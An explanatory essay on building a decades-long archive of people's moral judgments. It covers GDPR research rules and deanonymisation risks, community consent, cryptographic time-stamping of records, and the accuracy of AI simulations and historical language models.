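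Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for research and public-interest archiving. Researchers must use anonymous data when it is sufficient for their purpose. An archive that follows the same people from 2026 to 2036 can't do this, because it has to match each person's answers over time. It should replace names with codes and store the key separately, a practice known in law as pseudonymisation. Coded records are still personal data if the holder could reasonably identify the people in them, and the EDPB says organisations shouldn't let people think such records are anonymous.

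The law allows long storage for research only if the kind of research is specified. The EDPB expects archivists to say what future projects they foresee and to review regularly whether they still need the data. This is difficult for an archive meant for readers in 2076, whose questions nobody can foresee. A defensible plan would name the area of research, set a review every ten years and publish each review.

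Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased unless erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this exception narrowly. Deleting one person's data from a large sample seldom does serious damage, so an archive could hardly refuse a request from one of 1,500 survey respondents. It would have a stronger case if it held only six interviews from a small tradition, or if a study of change over time were still in progress. In one of the EDPB's examples, a software developer who has changed his first name asks an institute to delete his old one from a record of who wrote a program. The institute may refuse because its research depends on that history. A moral archive could seldom use this argument to keep a name, since the date of a judgment usually matters more than who made it.

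As of early December 2026, the original wording of these articles is still in force. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) explains that the package would also define scientific research in the regulation's articles for the first time. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and kept the existing definition of personal data, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 27 November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* still described negotiations between the Parliament and the member states as upcoming.

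The EU's Digital Omnibus package could make it easier to train AI on sensitive data. One proposal would create an exception for such data when they appear "incidentally" in AI training, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). A moral archive collects beliefs deliberately, so a developer would have trouble relying on this exception to train on its records. An archivist should check the final text before offering the records for training.

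### Why removing names is not enough

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that Claude had held with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and 125 were with scientists. These interviews were separate from the much larger set with Claude users.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used widely available AI models to look for the scientists' publications. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, Li linked six to specific publications. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

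Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the interviewees in 33 of the same interviews and judged that they had identified nine. Their system named two more people, but the transcripts contradicted those matches. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm any of these identifications. For a firmer test, the researchers removed the direct identifiers from 338 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News whose owners had publicly linked them to their real names. The system correctly named 226 of the owners, or 67 per cent. About one in ten of the names it gave was wrong.

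Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link an account to their real name are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide. Scientists are also unusually easy to trace because they publish descriptions of their work. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users across film forums while keeping wrong matches to 1 per cent, they matched only 2.8 per cent of the users. Most contributors to a moral archive would be harder to identify than the scientists, but people explaining their moral judgments often mention divorces, illnesses and disputes that may also appear in court files or on a relative's social media page. The contributor in the invented record had a dispute with a landlord in October 2026, which might be enough to identify them in a small town.

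The risk also grows after publication. Li points out that more of the scientists will become identifiable as their unfinished papers come out and AI models improve. Contributors to a moral archive face this growing risk for decades. Mistaken matches do harm too, since a stranger could face abuse for someone else's opinion.

Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. Anthropic called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson quoted in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* said that Anthropic had not attributed any answers to individuals and that participants knew their answers would be public.

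This answers the charge that Anthropic published the interviews without permission. But people can agree to publication and still expect that nobody will connect the words to them. Li quotes the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", though it comes from the script for interviews with the general workforce, not with scientists. After Li complained, Anthropic clarified the dataset's description and left the transcripts online. An archivist should tell contributors plainly that a determined reader may be able to identify them.

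Li also found that some scientists became identifiable only through details they added in reply to follow-up questions. Showing contributors the whole transcript before it enters the archive would help, as would letting them remove or blur details, with a mark at each cut. The short fields also need care. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a ZIP code, a birth date and a gender were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. An age band and a region are safer, and usually precise enough for comparing opinion.

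### Communities and refusal

Individual consent doesn't address the harm a result can do to a group, even when it identifies nobody. If the archive shows that most members of a small religious community approve of something most people outside it find shocking, every member may suffer for it, including those who disagreed or never took part.

In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. The consent form used the broad phrase "behavioral/medical disorders", but this did not make the later uses acceptable to the people concerned. In 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000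 and return the samples.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In a moral archive, the principles could work like this:

- *Collective benefit*: the community receives something it wants, such as copies of its elders' recordings in its own language.
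- *Authority to control*: the community helps to decide who may use the material, and can change the terms.
- *Responsibility*: the archivist reports back on how people have used the material and trains community members to look after it.
- *Ethics*: the community's own idea of harm counts when the archivist assesses a project, including harm to later generations.

European law contains much less about groups. The EDPB recommends that genetic research on isolated populations include information campaigns that explain the risk of stigma. This is good advice for a moral archive too, but an information campaign does not give a community a way to refuse.

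A community should be able to refuse before recording starts, and the archivist should then note the refusal if the community permits, so that a reader in 2076 doesn't mistake the gap for a lack of interest. Cases where leaders refuse but a member wants to take part are harder. The leaders may be protecting teachings that belong to the whole community, or they may be silencing a reformer, and the archivist first has to establish who speaks for the tradition. A reasonable rule is that the community controls shared teachings and ceremonies, while adult members control their own judgments. But in a tiny community, one member's answers may expose the others, and the only fair course may then be to seal the record or decline it.

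Some material should stay out of the archive. Secret or sacred teachings are one example, unless the people responsible for them ask to have them preserved. Admissions of serious crime are another, because an archivist can't promise to keep them secret, and interviewers should say so before asking any questions. Boston College recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland on the understanding that their interviews would stay sealed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors subpoenaed some of the recordings at the request of the British authorities, and police later received them.

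The archive should also leave out details that identify third parties. The uncle in the laptop case has not consented, and readers who can identify his nephew can also identify him.

### Text from people nobody asked

Public posts are not automatically free to use. For sensitive data, the EDPB asks whether the person clearly chose to show them to the general public, and it tells researchers to check the platform's settings. Someone who posts on an open Reddit forum has arguably made that choice about their own beliefs, but they can't make it for a mother-in-law whose religion they may describe in the same post. Posts on r/AmItheAsshole are nearly always about other people, so this problem affects most of the collection.

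Even when using a post is legal, it may not be fair. A person who asked for advice under a throwaway name in 2018 agreed at most to strangers reading the story that week. Asking thousands of them for consent is rarely possible, but an archivist can post a notice on the forum, offer a simple way to opt out, drop usernames and check whether authors have since deleted their posts. Searching for an exact quotation can lead to its author, so it is better to publish counts and paraphrases and keep the original wording for approved researchers. The archivist should normally remove deleted posts from the archive too, even though this loses some evidence of what people thought before chatbots.

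### Contributors who have died

The GDPR does not cover dead people's personal data, though member states may make their own rules. Some contributors will die before the archive has many readers, so it should ask all contributors in advance whether their record should stay as it is after their death, become more open after a set time, or close. Relatives can report a death, but they should not be able to alter or withdraw a judgment unless the contributor gave them that power. A son who is embarrassed by his father's views on marriage has an interest in the matter, but he should not have that power by default because the views are his father's.

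People who died long ago never had the chance to consent to having their writing archived. A letter from 1850 can seldom harm anyone now, but one from 1960 may reveal that the writer's daughter, who is still alive, was adopted. Census offices reduce this risk by delaying release. American census records become public after 72 years, and those of England and Wales after 100. A similar delay would suit private letters and diaries. Anthropologists' field notes need a further check, however old the notes are, because descendants of the people described may object to their release.

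### A plan for access

A percentage and a recorded interview need different levels of access, so the plan below has four tiers. Each record starts in the most restricted tier and stays there until someone has reviewed it.

| Tier | Contents | Who may use it | Use with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Questions, methods, percentages for large groups, and quotations that contributors have approved | Anyone | No practical limit, so it holds only what contributors have released for any use, including training |
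| Registered | Coded verdicts and confidence ratings, with age bands and regions | Researchers who sign a contract that bans re-identification | Testing, if contributors agreed, on systems that don't keep the data |
| Secure | Full reasons, objections, transcripts and scraped originals | Researchers with an approved project, on the archive's own computers | Models run inside the archive, and leave only after a privacy check and with contributors' consent to training |
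| Sealed | Names, contact details, the key to the codes and material under a time limit | Two or three named staff | None |

A committee should decide which projects can use the secure tier. The EDPB suggests including representatives of the people whose data the archive holds, as well as experts in research and privacy. Communities should decide about their own shared material. The archive should publish the committee's decisions so that others can see whether it is approving every project, which would leave contributors unprotected, or refusing every project, which would make the archive's claims impossible to check. Outside auditors also need access to the secure tier to check those claims.

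Developers can test a model by bringing it to the archive, running it on hidden questions and taking away only the score. This protects contributors and keeps the answers out of training data. A model trained on the answers could not be fairly tested on them.

### A consent form in outline

The form should be short enough to read in ten minutes, and someone should be available to answer questions. Contributors should be able to refuse any optional use and still take part for the same payment. The wording here is a draft, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to each country.

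| Part | Draft wording or choice |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "We keep dated records of moral judgments for research on how moral opinion differs and changes. Some of this research hasn't been thought of yet." |
| Contents | "We will keep your answers, your reasons, any recording you agree to, and some facts about you and your use of AI." |
| Identification | "We will remove your name. Someone may still work out who you are, and this may get easier over time." |
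| Limits of secrecy | "A court may order us to hand over records. Please don't tell us about serious crimes." |
| Optional uses | Separate yes or no for quotation, testing AI, training AI, imitating you with AI, and linking your answers to other data |
| Future contact | Never; for follow-up questions; for new uses. By post, phone or email |
| After death | Keep the same terms; open the record after a chosen number of years; close it |
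| If the archive closes | "Your record will go only to a body that accepts these terms. If there is none, we will delete it." |
| Withdrawal | "You can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. We can't recall results or copies that are already public." |

Contributors should sign separately to agree to take part and to agree to the use of their personal data. The EDPB points out that these are different kinds of consent, and that one does not always satisfy the rules for the other.

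### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

When a contributor withdraws, the archive can stop contacting them, delete their record and its entry in the key, and order registered researchers to delete their copies. It should then confirm in writing that it has done so. The archive also has to delete the record from its backups, which may take some weeks. Deleting one person's record need not destroy the proof of when other people answered, as the next section explains.

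Some effects of a contribution will remain after withdrawal. Under European law, research done before the withdrawal stays lawful, and published percentages will still include the person's answer. The archive can't find one person's answers in data it has truly anonymised, or recall a file that a stranger downloaded from the open tier. The only reliable way to remove one record's influence from a trained AI model is to retrain the model without it. Contributors who might want to withdraw later should therefore think hardest about open publication and AI training.

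Withdrawals can also distort the record, because people may be more likely to leave if their old view has become disreputable. Suppose half the sample called an act wrong in 2026, and by 2036 a tenth of those people have withdrawn out of embarrassment. The 2026 figure calculated from the remaining records would be 47.4 per cent instead of 50. A few random withdrawals hardly matter, since losing 30 of 1,500 people raises the margin of error by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To prevent selective withdrawals from distorting the record, the archive should calculate and publish its main percentages soon after collection, for groups large enough to hide any one person, and report how many people withdraw each year.

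## Fixing the date and preserving the files

An archivist who can delete a contributor's record can also alter it, or write a new one and date it 2026, without leaving a trace in the digital file. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, contrast such files with a bound laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide. They propose a way for outsiders to check that a file existed by a certain date without having to trust the person who kept it.

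### How to seal a record

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and always gives the same string for the same file. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file changes nearly all of them, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Sealing a day's records takes five steps:

1. Add a long random value to each record, so that the archive can later delete the record safely, and compute the hash.
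2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair. Repeat until one value remains. This structure is a hash tree, and its top value depends on every record.
3. Send the top value to a time-stamping authority, an organisation that adds the date and time and signs the result.
4. Publish the top value somewhere the archive can't alter it.
5. Store with each record the few hashes a reader will need to recompute the top value.

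Suppose four people judge the laptop sale on the same day. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses three-digit hashes and a simple rule for joining two of them. We multiply the left hash by 37 and the right hash by 91, add the results and keep the last three digits.

| Level | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Hashes of A, B, C and D | 482, 157, 903, 266 |
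| A and B | 482 × 37 + 157 × 91 = 32,121 | 121 |
| C and D | 903 × 37 + 266 × 91 = 57,617 | 617 |
| Top value | 121 × 37 + 617 × 91 = 60,624 | 624 |

In 2036 a reader wants to check record B. The archive supplies the record and two hashes, 482 and 617, and the reader finds the top value, 624, in an old newspaper. The reader hashes the record and gets 157, joins it with 482 to get 121, and joins that with 617 to get 624. If someone had changed B's verdict and its hash had become 158, the reader would have got 991 instead of 624.

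The reader never sees the other three records. The proof stays short as the archive grows, since each record's proof needs at most 11 hashes in a tree of 1,500 records and 20 in a tree of a million. The example's rule would be useless in practice, because a forger could try altered records until one gave 157. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results, which makes that kind of search impractical.

The usual standard for the third step is RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001). The authority receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about the contributors. It adds the time and a serial number, then signs the result with a secret key that it uses for nothing else. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key should be able to produce it.

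A dishonest authority, or a thief with its key, could still issue a stamp with a false date. Adams and colleagues suggest getting stamps from two authorities. Haber and Stornetta propose including part of each certificate in the next, so that nobody can insert a backdated one without redoing all the certificates that followed.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) recommends printing the top value in a newspaper as a separate check, because a forger would have to change the copies in many libraries. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *the first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the 1991 ideas since 1995, and a 2018 photograph shows its hash at the time printed in the New York Times.

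### What a seal doesn't prove

A seal shows that a file with exactly these contents existed by a certain date. It doesn't show that a person wrote the answer or that the answer was honest, so a sealed file may still contain reasons that a contributor pasted in from a chatbot. The seal does rule out models released later, since a model released in 2036 can't have written a file sealed in 2026.

A seal also doesn't show that the answer wasn't written earlier. Haber and Stornetta say that a time stamp is generally evidence only against backdating. Bayer and colleagues explain that one can show a document was created after a certain moment only if it contains something nobody could have predicted before then. For example, a contributor could read out that morning's headlines at the start of a recorded interview. This helps only if the recording is continuous, because otherwise someone could add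 new headlines to an old answer.

An archive could also seal two versions of a record and later produce whichever suited it. The best protection is to seal everything on the day it arrives, along with a numbered list of the day's records, so that a reader can see whether any are missing or duplicated. Haber and Stornetta point out that routine sealing works well when nobody knows which documents will matter, and that is the case here, because nobody in 2026 can be sure which answers someone will want to change in 2050.

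### Why seals weaken

If somebody breaks a hash function, every earlier seal that relied on it becomes doubtful. A dishonest archivist could prepare two records with the same hash, one marked "wrong" and the other "not wrong", seal the first and replace it with the second years later. Most pairs of files with matching hashes would contain gibberish, which makes the fraud harder, but a forger could hide the gibberish in a field meant for a random value.

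MD5 and SHA-1, the two hash functions that Adams and colleagues used as examples in 2001, are now unsafe for time-stamping. In 2015, the American standards agency NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new time stamps (NIST, 2022). In February 2017, researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google announced the first practical way to make two files with the same SHA-1 hash (Vumetric, *Goodbye SHA-1*, 2022).

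Signatures are a more urgent worry. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the methods at risk, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, aren't affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Time-stamping authorities commonly sign with one or the other. A month earlier, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) had reported that AI agents had cut the cost of forging signatures made with short, outdated RSA keys.

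Someone who can forge an authority's signature can create a stamp today dated 2019. A top value printed in a 2019 newspaper remains good evidence because it doesn't depend on a signature. An archive starting now should therefore publish its top values and choose authorities that use post-quantum signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group that reviews threats to cryptography, recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that each method is easy to replace. An archive could follow this advice by using two authorities with different kinds of signature.

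### Renewing a seal

A time stamp can outlast the cryptographic methods it relies on if the archivist adds a new stamp before those methods fail. The new stamp has to cover both the document and the old certificate, because once the hash function fails, the old certificate might also match a different document. Haber and Stornetta first thought it was enough to stamp the old certificate, but corrected this a year later in work with Bayer.

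*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) standardized renewal as RFC 4998. It defines one procedure for weak signatures and another for weak hash functions. The dates below are invented.

| Year | Event | What the archivist or reader does |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Records arrive | Seals them with SHA-256 and a signed stamp |
| 2034 | The signature method is weakening | Has the old stamp stamped again, without opening the records |
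| 2049 | SHA-256 is weakening | Hashes every record again with a new function, together with its earlier proofs, and gets a stamp for the new tree |
| 2076 | A reader checks a record | Confirms that each method was still sound when the next stamp took over |

If SHA-256 failed in 2048, renewing the stamp in 2049 would be too late, because the new stamp would prove only that the file existed in 2049. The archivist may also learn of a failure too late to renew in time. The December announcement illustrates this problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding exactly when they found the weaknesses. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two sets of proofs, with different hash functions, authorities and signature methods. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* describes a free software component that carries out both kinds of renewal, so archivists don't have to write their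 own.

Secrecy can't be renewed in the same way. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If someone intercepts an encrypted interview in 2026, putting stronger encryption on the archive's copy in 2030 won't protect the intercepted one. Institutions should send each other sensitive files with post-quantum encryption or on a hand-carried drive. The seal should cover the unencrypted record so that the archive can change the encryption without breaking the proof.

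### Deleting one record without breaking the rest

When a contributor withdraws, the archive has to delete the record but can keep its hash. If contributor B withdraws, A's proof still works because it uses only the numbers 157 and 617. C's and D's proofs also still work, because each uses the other's hash and 121.

Without the random value, the hash that remains after deletion could reveal B's answer. A short coded record might have three possible verdicts, ten levels of confidence, seven age bands and 12 regions, for 2,520 combinations. A computer could hash them all in well under a second and find the match. Including a different random value of 64 characters in each record prevents this, provided the archive deletes the value along with the record and has researchers delete their copies of both. The random value also hides whether two contributors gave identical answers, which matching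 hashes would otherwise reveal.

The same technique can let a researcher check a verdict and its date without seeing the reasons. The archivist gives each field its own random value and hash, then combines the field hashes into one hash for the record.

### Citing a version

Datasets also change for legitimate reasons. According to the European Values Study, its joint file with the World Values Survey reached version 5.0.0 on 24 June 2024, after the World Values Survey had added India and Uzbekistan. Earlier versions have the same title but lack the Indian answers, which date from after ChatGPT's release. The file also has two permanent identifiers, one from each programme, so a reader could mistake it for two datasets.

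Later readers should cite the archive's name, version number and date. The citation can also include the top value of that version's hash tree, so that others can confirm they have the same file. The archive also needs a public log of what changed between versions and why. A sensible rule is to change the first part of the version number when maintainers add or remove records, the second when they correct an answer or a weight, and the third when they fix spelling or labels.

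Withdrawals complicate this, because the archive has to remove the person's records from old versions too. Someone who looks up version 2.0.0 may find 1,470 records where the original author had 1,500. The hashes of the 30 removed records stay in the archive, so a reader can check that withdrawals explain the difference.

### Keeping the files readable

In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on special video discs to mark the 900th anniversary of Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England. By the early 2000s hardly any working machines could read the discs, though people can still read the original book. Plain text, simple tables and uncompressed sound are safer than any format that needs one company's program. The archive should also keep a transcript of each recording.

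The archive should store the questionnaire, every translation, the interviewers' instructions and the list of codes with the answers, and include them all in the same hash tree. Without the list of codes, nobody can interpret a column of ones and twos, and a link to a survey company's website is likely to fail within a few years.

Several institutions should hold copies, preferably in different countries and with different funders. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its copy in any decade. A single copy has a 59 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. With three copies that nobody checks, the chance that at least one lasts is 93 per cent. If the institutions compare copies every ten years and replace any that are missing, the chance rises to about 99.5 per cent. These figures hold only if the losses are independent, which they aren't when all three institutions rent space from the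 same cloud company. There should be fewer copies of names and contact details, since each copy could leak.

The archive will need money for upkeep after the original grant ends. If upkeep costs $30,000 a year and an endowment earns 3 per cent above inflation, the archive needs an endowment of $1 million. Depositing the files with a national library or an established data archive is much cheaper, but the archivist should get the host institution's duties in writing, including who will renew the seals.

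Once a year, a program should recompute every hash to find damaged files. A file with a matching hash may still be impossible to open, so staff should also open a random sample on an ordinary new computer. If 1 per cent of files no longer open, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An outsider should try to verify a few records using only the archive's written instructions.

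### Signs of a failing archive

Most of these signs are visible from outside, or come out when someone asks:

- The newest stamp relies on a method that a standards agency has told people to stop using.
- The file has changed but its version number hasn't.
- The archive stopped reporting withdrawals several years ago, or never started.
- One person holds all the passwords, or one account pays for every copy.
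- Nobody outside the archive has verified a record in the past two years.
- The questionnaire is missing in one of the languages in which people answered.
- Funding ends within two years and no other institution has agreed to take the files.
- Researchers who ask for access get no reply.

An outdated time stamp needs attention first, because a later grant can pay for staff and storage but not for a stamp with an earlier date.

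## Asking the archive questions it did not put to people

A researcher who opens the archive in 2076 will probably have a question that nobody asked in 2026. Suppose that by then people leave most bargaining to software, and the researcher wants to know whether people in 2026 would still have blamed the nephew if a program had backed out of the laptop sale for him. Many of the contributors will be dead. The researcher could have a language model imitate them from what they told the archive, or question a historical language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. Both methods produce predictions, and a reader needs to know how often the predictions are wrong, and for which people.

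### Simulating people from their interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults each talk to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours in the summer of 2024. The interviews covered people's life stories, work, health, money and politics. Participants then answered the core questions of the long-running US General Social Survey, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

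To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview transcript and asked it to predict their survey answers. They dropped 27 survey questions that were worded almost the same as interview questions, which left 150. They also tried giving the model other information, always leaving out the answer it had to predict. The table shows the results with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, from the paper's November 2026 revision.

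| Information given to the model | Answers predicted correctly | After dividing by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 77% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 88% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| For comparison: the same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

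The first version of the paper, in 2024, reported 85 per cent for interviews, a figure people still quote. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is a divided score, not raw agreement, and gives about 70 per cent for demographic details alone. With the same older model, GPT-4o, the revised paper gives 83 per cent for interviews, 82 for survey answers and 86 for both. The drop from 85 to 83 probably comes from removing the 27 overlapping questions.

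### Why the score is divided

The divided score is:

*normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers the model predicts ÷ share the person repeats two weeks later*

Suppose Ana answers 100 questions, then answers them again two weeks later and gives the same answer to 80. If a model predicts 72 of her first answers, a raw score of 72 per cent makes it look worse than it is, because some of the misses come from her own inconsistency. Dividing 72 by 80 gives 90 per cent, which is the model's accuracy relative to her own consistency.

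The divided score can be high even for a method that uses no information about the individual. Picking the sample's most common answer to every question would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, or about 75 per cent after division. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency (79.5 per cent) a method closes. With interviews and survey answers together, the model closes (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 67 per cent, of the gap. With interviews alone, it closes half.

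A model can also score above 100 per cent. Suppose Ana gives her usual answer to two-option questions 85 per cent of the time. By the earlier calculation, two of her answers to the same question will match 74.5 per cent of the time. A model that always named her usual answer would be right 85 per cent of the time and score 114 per cent. A score of 92 per cent therefore leaves more room for improvement than it seems to.

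### How well this works for moral questions

The interviews helped least with questions about social and moral attitudes, which matter most here. When Park and colleagues checked 200 transcripts, participants had stated or implied the answer to 70 per cent of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24 per cent of those about attitudes, including 1 per cent where they had stated it outright. The model predicted attitudes better from people's other survey answers than from their interviews. This suggests that an archive should collect verdicts and reasons about many related cases rather than life stories. Long interviews may also be unnecessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript.

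When the model predicted whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong, its input included that person's verdict on sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16. A researcher in 2076 who asks about a new topic may not have an answer to such a closely related question.

Extra information about people didn't improve predictions of their choices in the money games, which measure sharing, trust and cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic details and 0.28 when guessing the average choice. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. So an accurate prediction of what someone says about fairness is poor evidence of what they would do.

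Simulated people also fit political types too neatly. Among the participants, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 among simulations based on demographic details and 0.38 among those based on interviews and survey answers. A historian who relied on the simulations would overestimate how strongly people's attitudes correlated with their ideology.

Other tests have been less encouraging. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which "digital twins", simulations of particular people, failed to reproduce those people's views. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns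 of the polling company Verasight report that their digital twins came within about 2 percentage points of a real poll on President Trump's approval and on voting for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, researchers at Prolific tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans, partly from interviews, and recommend using simulation to explore ideas but not for measurement.

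Pew, Verasight and Prolific all survey real people, so they have some interest in this conclusion. Park's team has at least as strong an interest on the other side, since four members have founded companies that simulate people and a fifth holds shares in one. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Park and colleagues mostly tested individual answers to questions that pollsters have asked for decades, while the pollsters wanted accurate percentages, including on new questions like the one the 2076 researcher would ask.

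A language model from 2076 will have learned from fifty more years of moral argument, so it may fill gaps in a contributor's record with later opinion. The archive should therefore store a model from 2026 that anyone can run, and seal it like any other file. Park and colleagues' results suggest this would lose little accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B, a freely downloadable model, predicted 69.0 per cent of participants' answers from their interviews and survey answers. Training it on other participants' answers to the same questions raised this to 75.2 per cent, but nobody will have such answers to a new question. By 2076 the stored model will itself be a historical language model, though one trained partly on machine-written text.

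### How historical language models work

For periods before anyone recorded such interviews, researchers train models on old text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1913 is not enough, because no instruction can remove what it has learned about later events. Their team in Zurich built the Ranke-4B family of models. Two other models trained on old text are talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*) and TypewriterLM (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*).

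| Model | Cut-off date | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | How its makers taught it to answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 80 billion | With texts from before each cut-off |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 260 billion | With etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, then with help from modern AI |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | With answers taken from old texts and questions written by AI |

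Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in the old text. After this stage it can only continue a passage, as is also true of the pre-1918 Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). To get a verdict on something like the laptop sale, a researcher could write an opening such as "A man who promises his horse to his uncle, then sells it to a stranger for more, has acted", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "dishonourably" and "sensibly". The researcher should try many wordings, because one word may be more likely simply for being more common. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the makers train the model on questions and answers so that people can ask it questions directly.

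### Later text that leaks in

Leakage means that text from after the cut-off date gets into the training material, usually because a catalogue gives the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and it had also learned details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials. Their filter used the year a series began, so it did not exclude later volumes.

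One of Ranke-4B's makers says in an online discussion (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025) that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date where several are possible. An archivist would apply the same cautious rule to found text.

One test for leakage measures how unexpected a model finds descriptions of events:

*bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes*

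If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the score is 1.2. Scores for historical models rise around the cut-off date, as they should, while a modern model's scores stay roughly flat. But a few leaked books can go unnoticed in an average, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models about 1,744 events. No model correctly explained and dated more than 0.1 per cent of the events after its cut-off.

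That result is weak evidence against leakage in TypewriterLM, because its best version explained and dated only 6.2 per cent of events from before the cut-off and would probably fail on most leaked events too. The result is more convincing for talkie, which explained and dated 34.5 per cent of the earlier events.

Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have entered their model unnoticed. A volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act may well contain arguments about racial equality, and these could affect the model's moral answers without adding a name or date that would reveal the leak.

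### Modern manners from fine-tuning

A model can also pick up modern attitudes when its makers teach it to answer questions. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore requires the text for both this stage and the initial training to date from before the cut-off.

TypewriterLM comes close to this rule. Its example answers use only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". However, Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked for modern knowledge. Talkie's makers began with old manuals, but used one version of Claude to grade its replies and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern web article. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from modern AI inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to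 its period.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses a looser filter that keeps modern examples if they contain no dates, real people or current events. This may be good enough for the economic research it was designed for but would be risky for moral questions. Advice that a wife should put her own career first could pass this filter, though many writers in 1913 would have objected to it.

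Levine and colleagues' grader scored talkie on how well it followed instructions, not on its values. Even so, a grader that gives balanced replies higher scores could train a model to present two sides of a question that most writers of 1930 thought settled. A researcher can check for this by giving the model the same cases before and after fine-tuning. If the verdicts differ, those from before fine-tuning are probably closer to the old texts.

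### Whether such a model is a witness to its time

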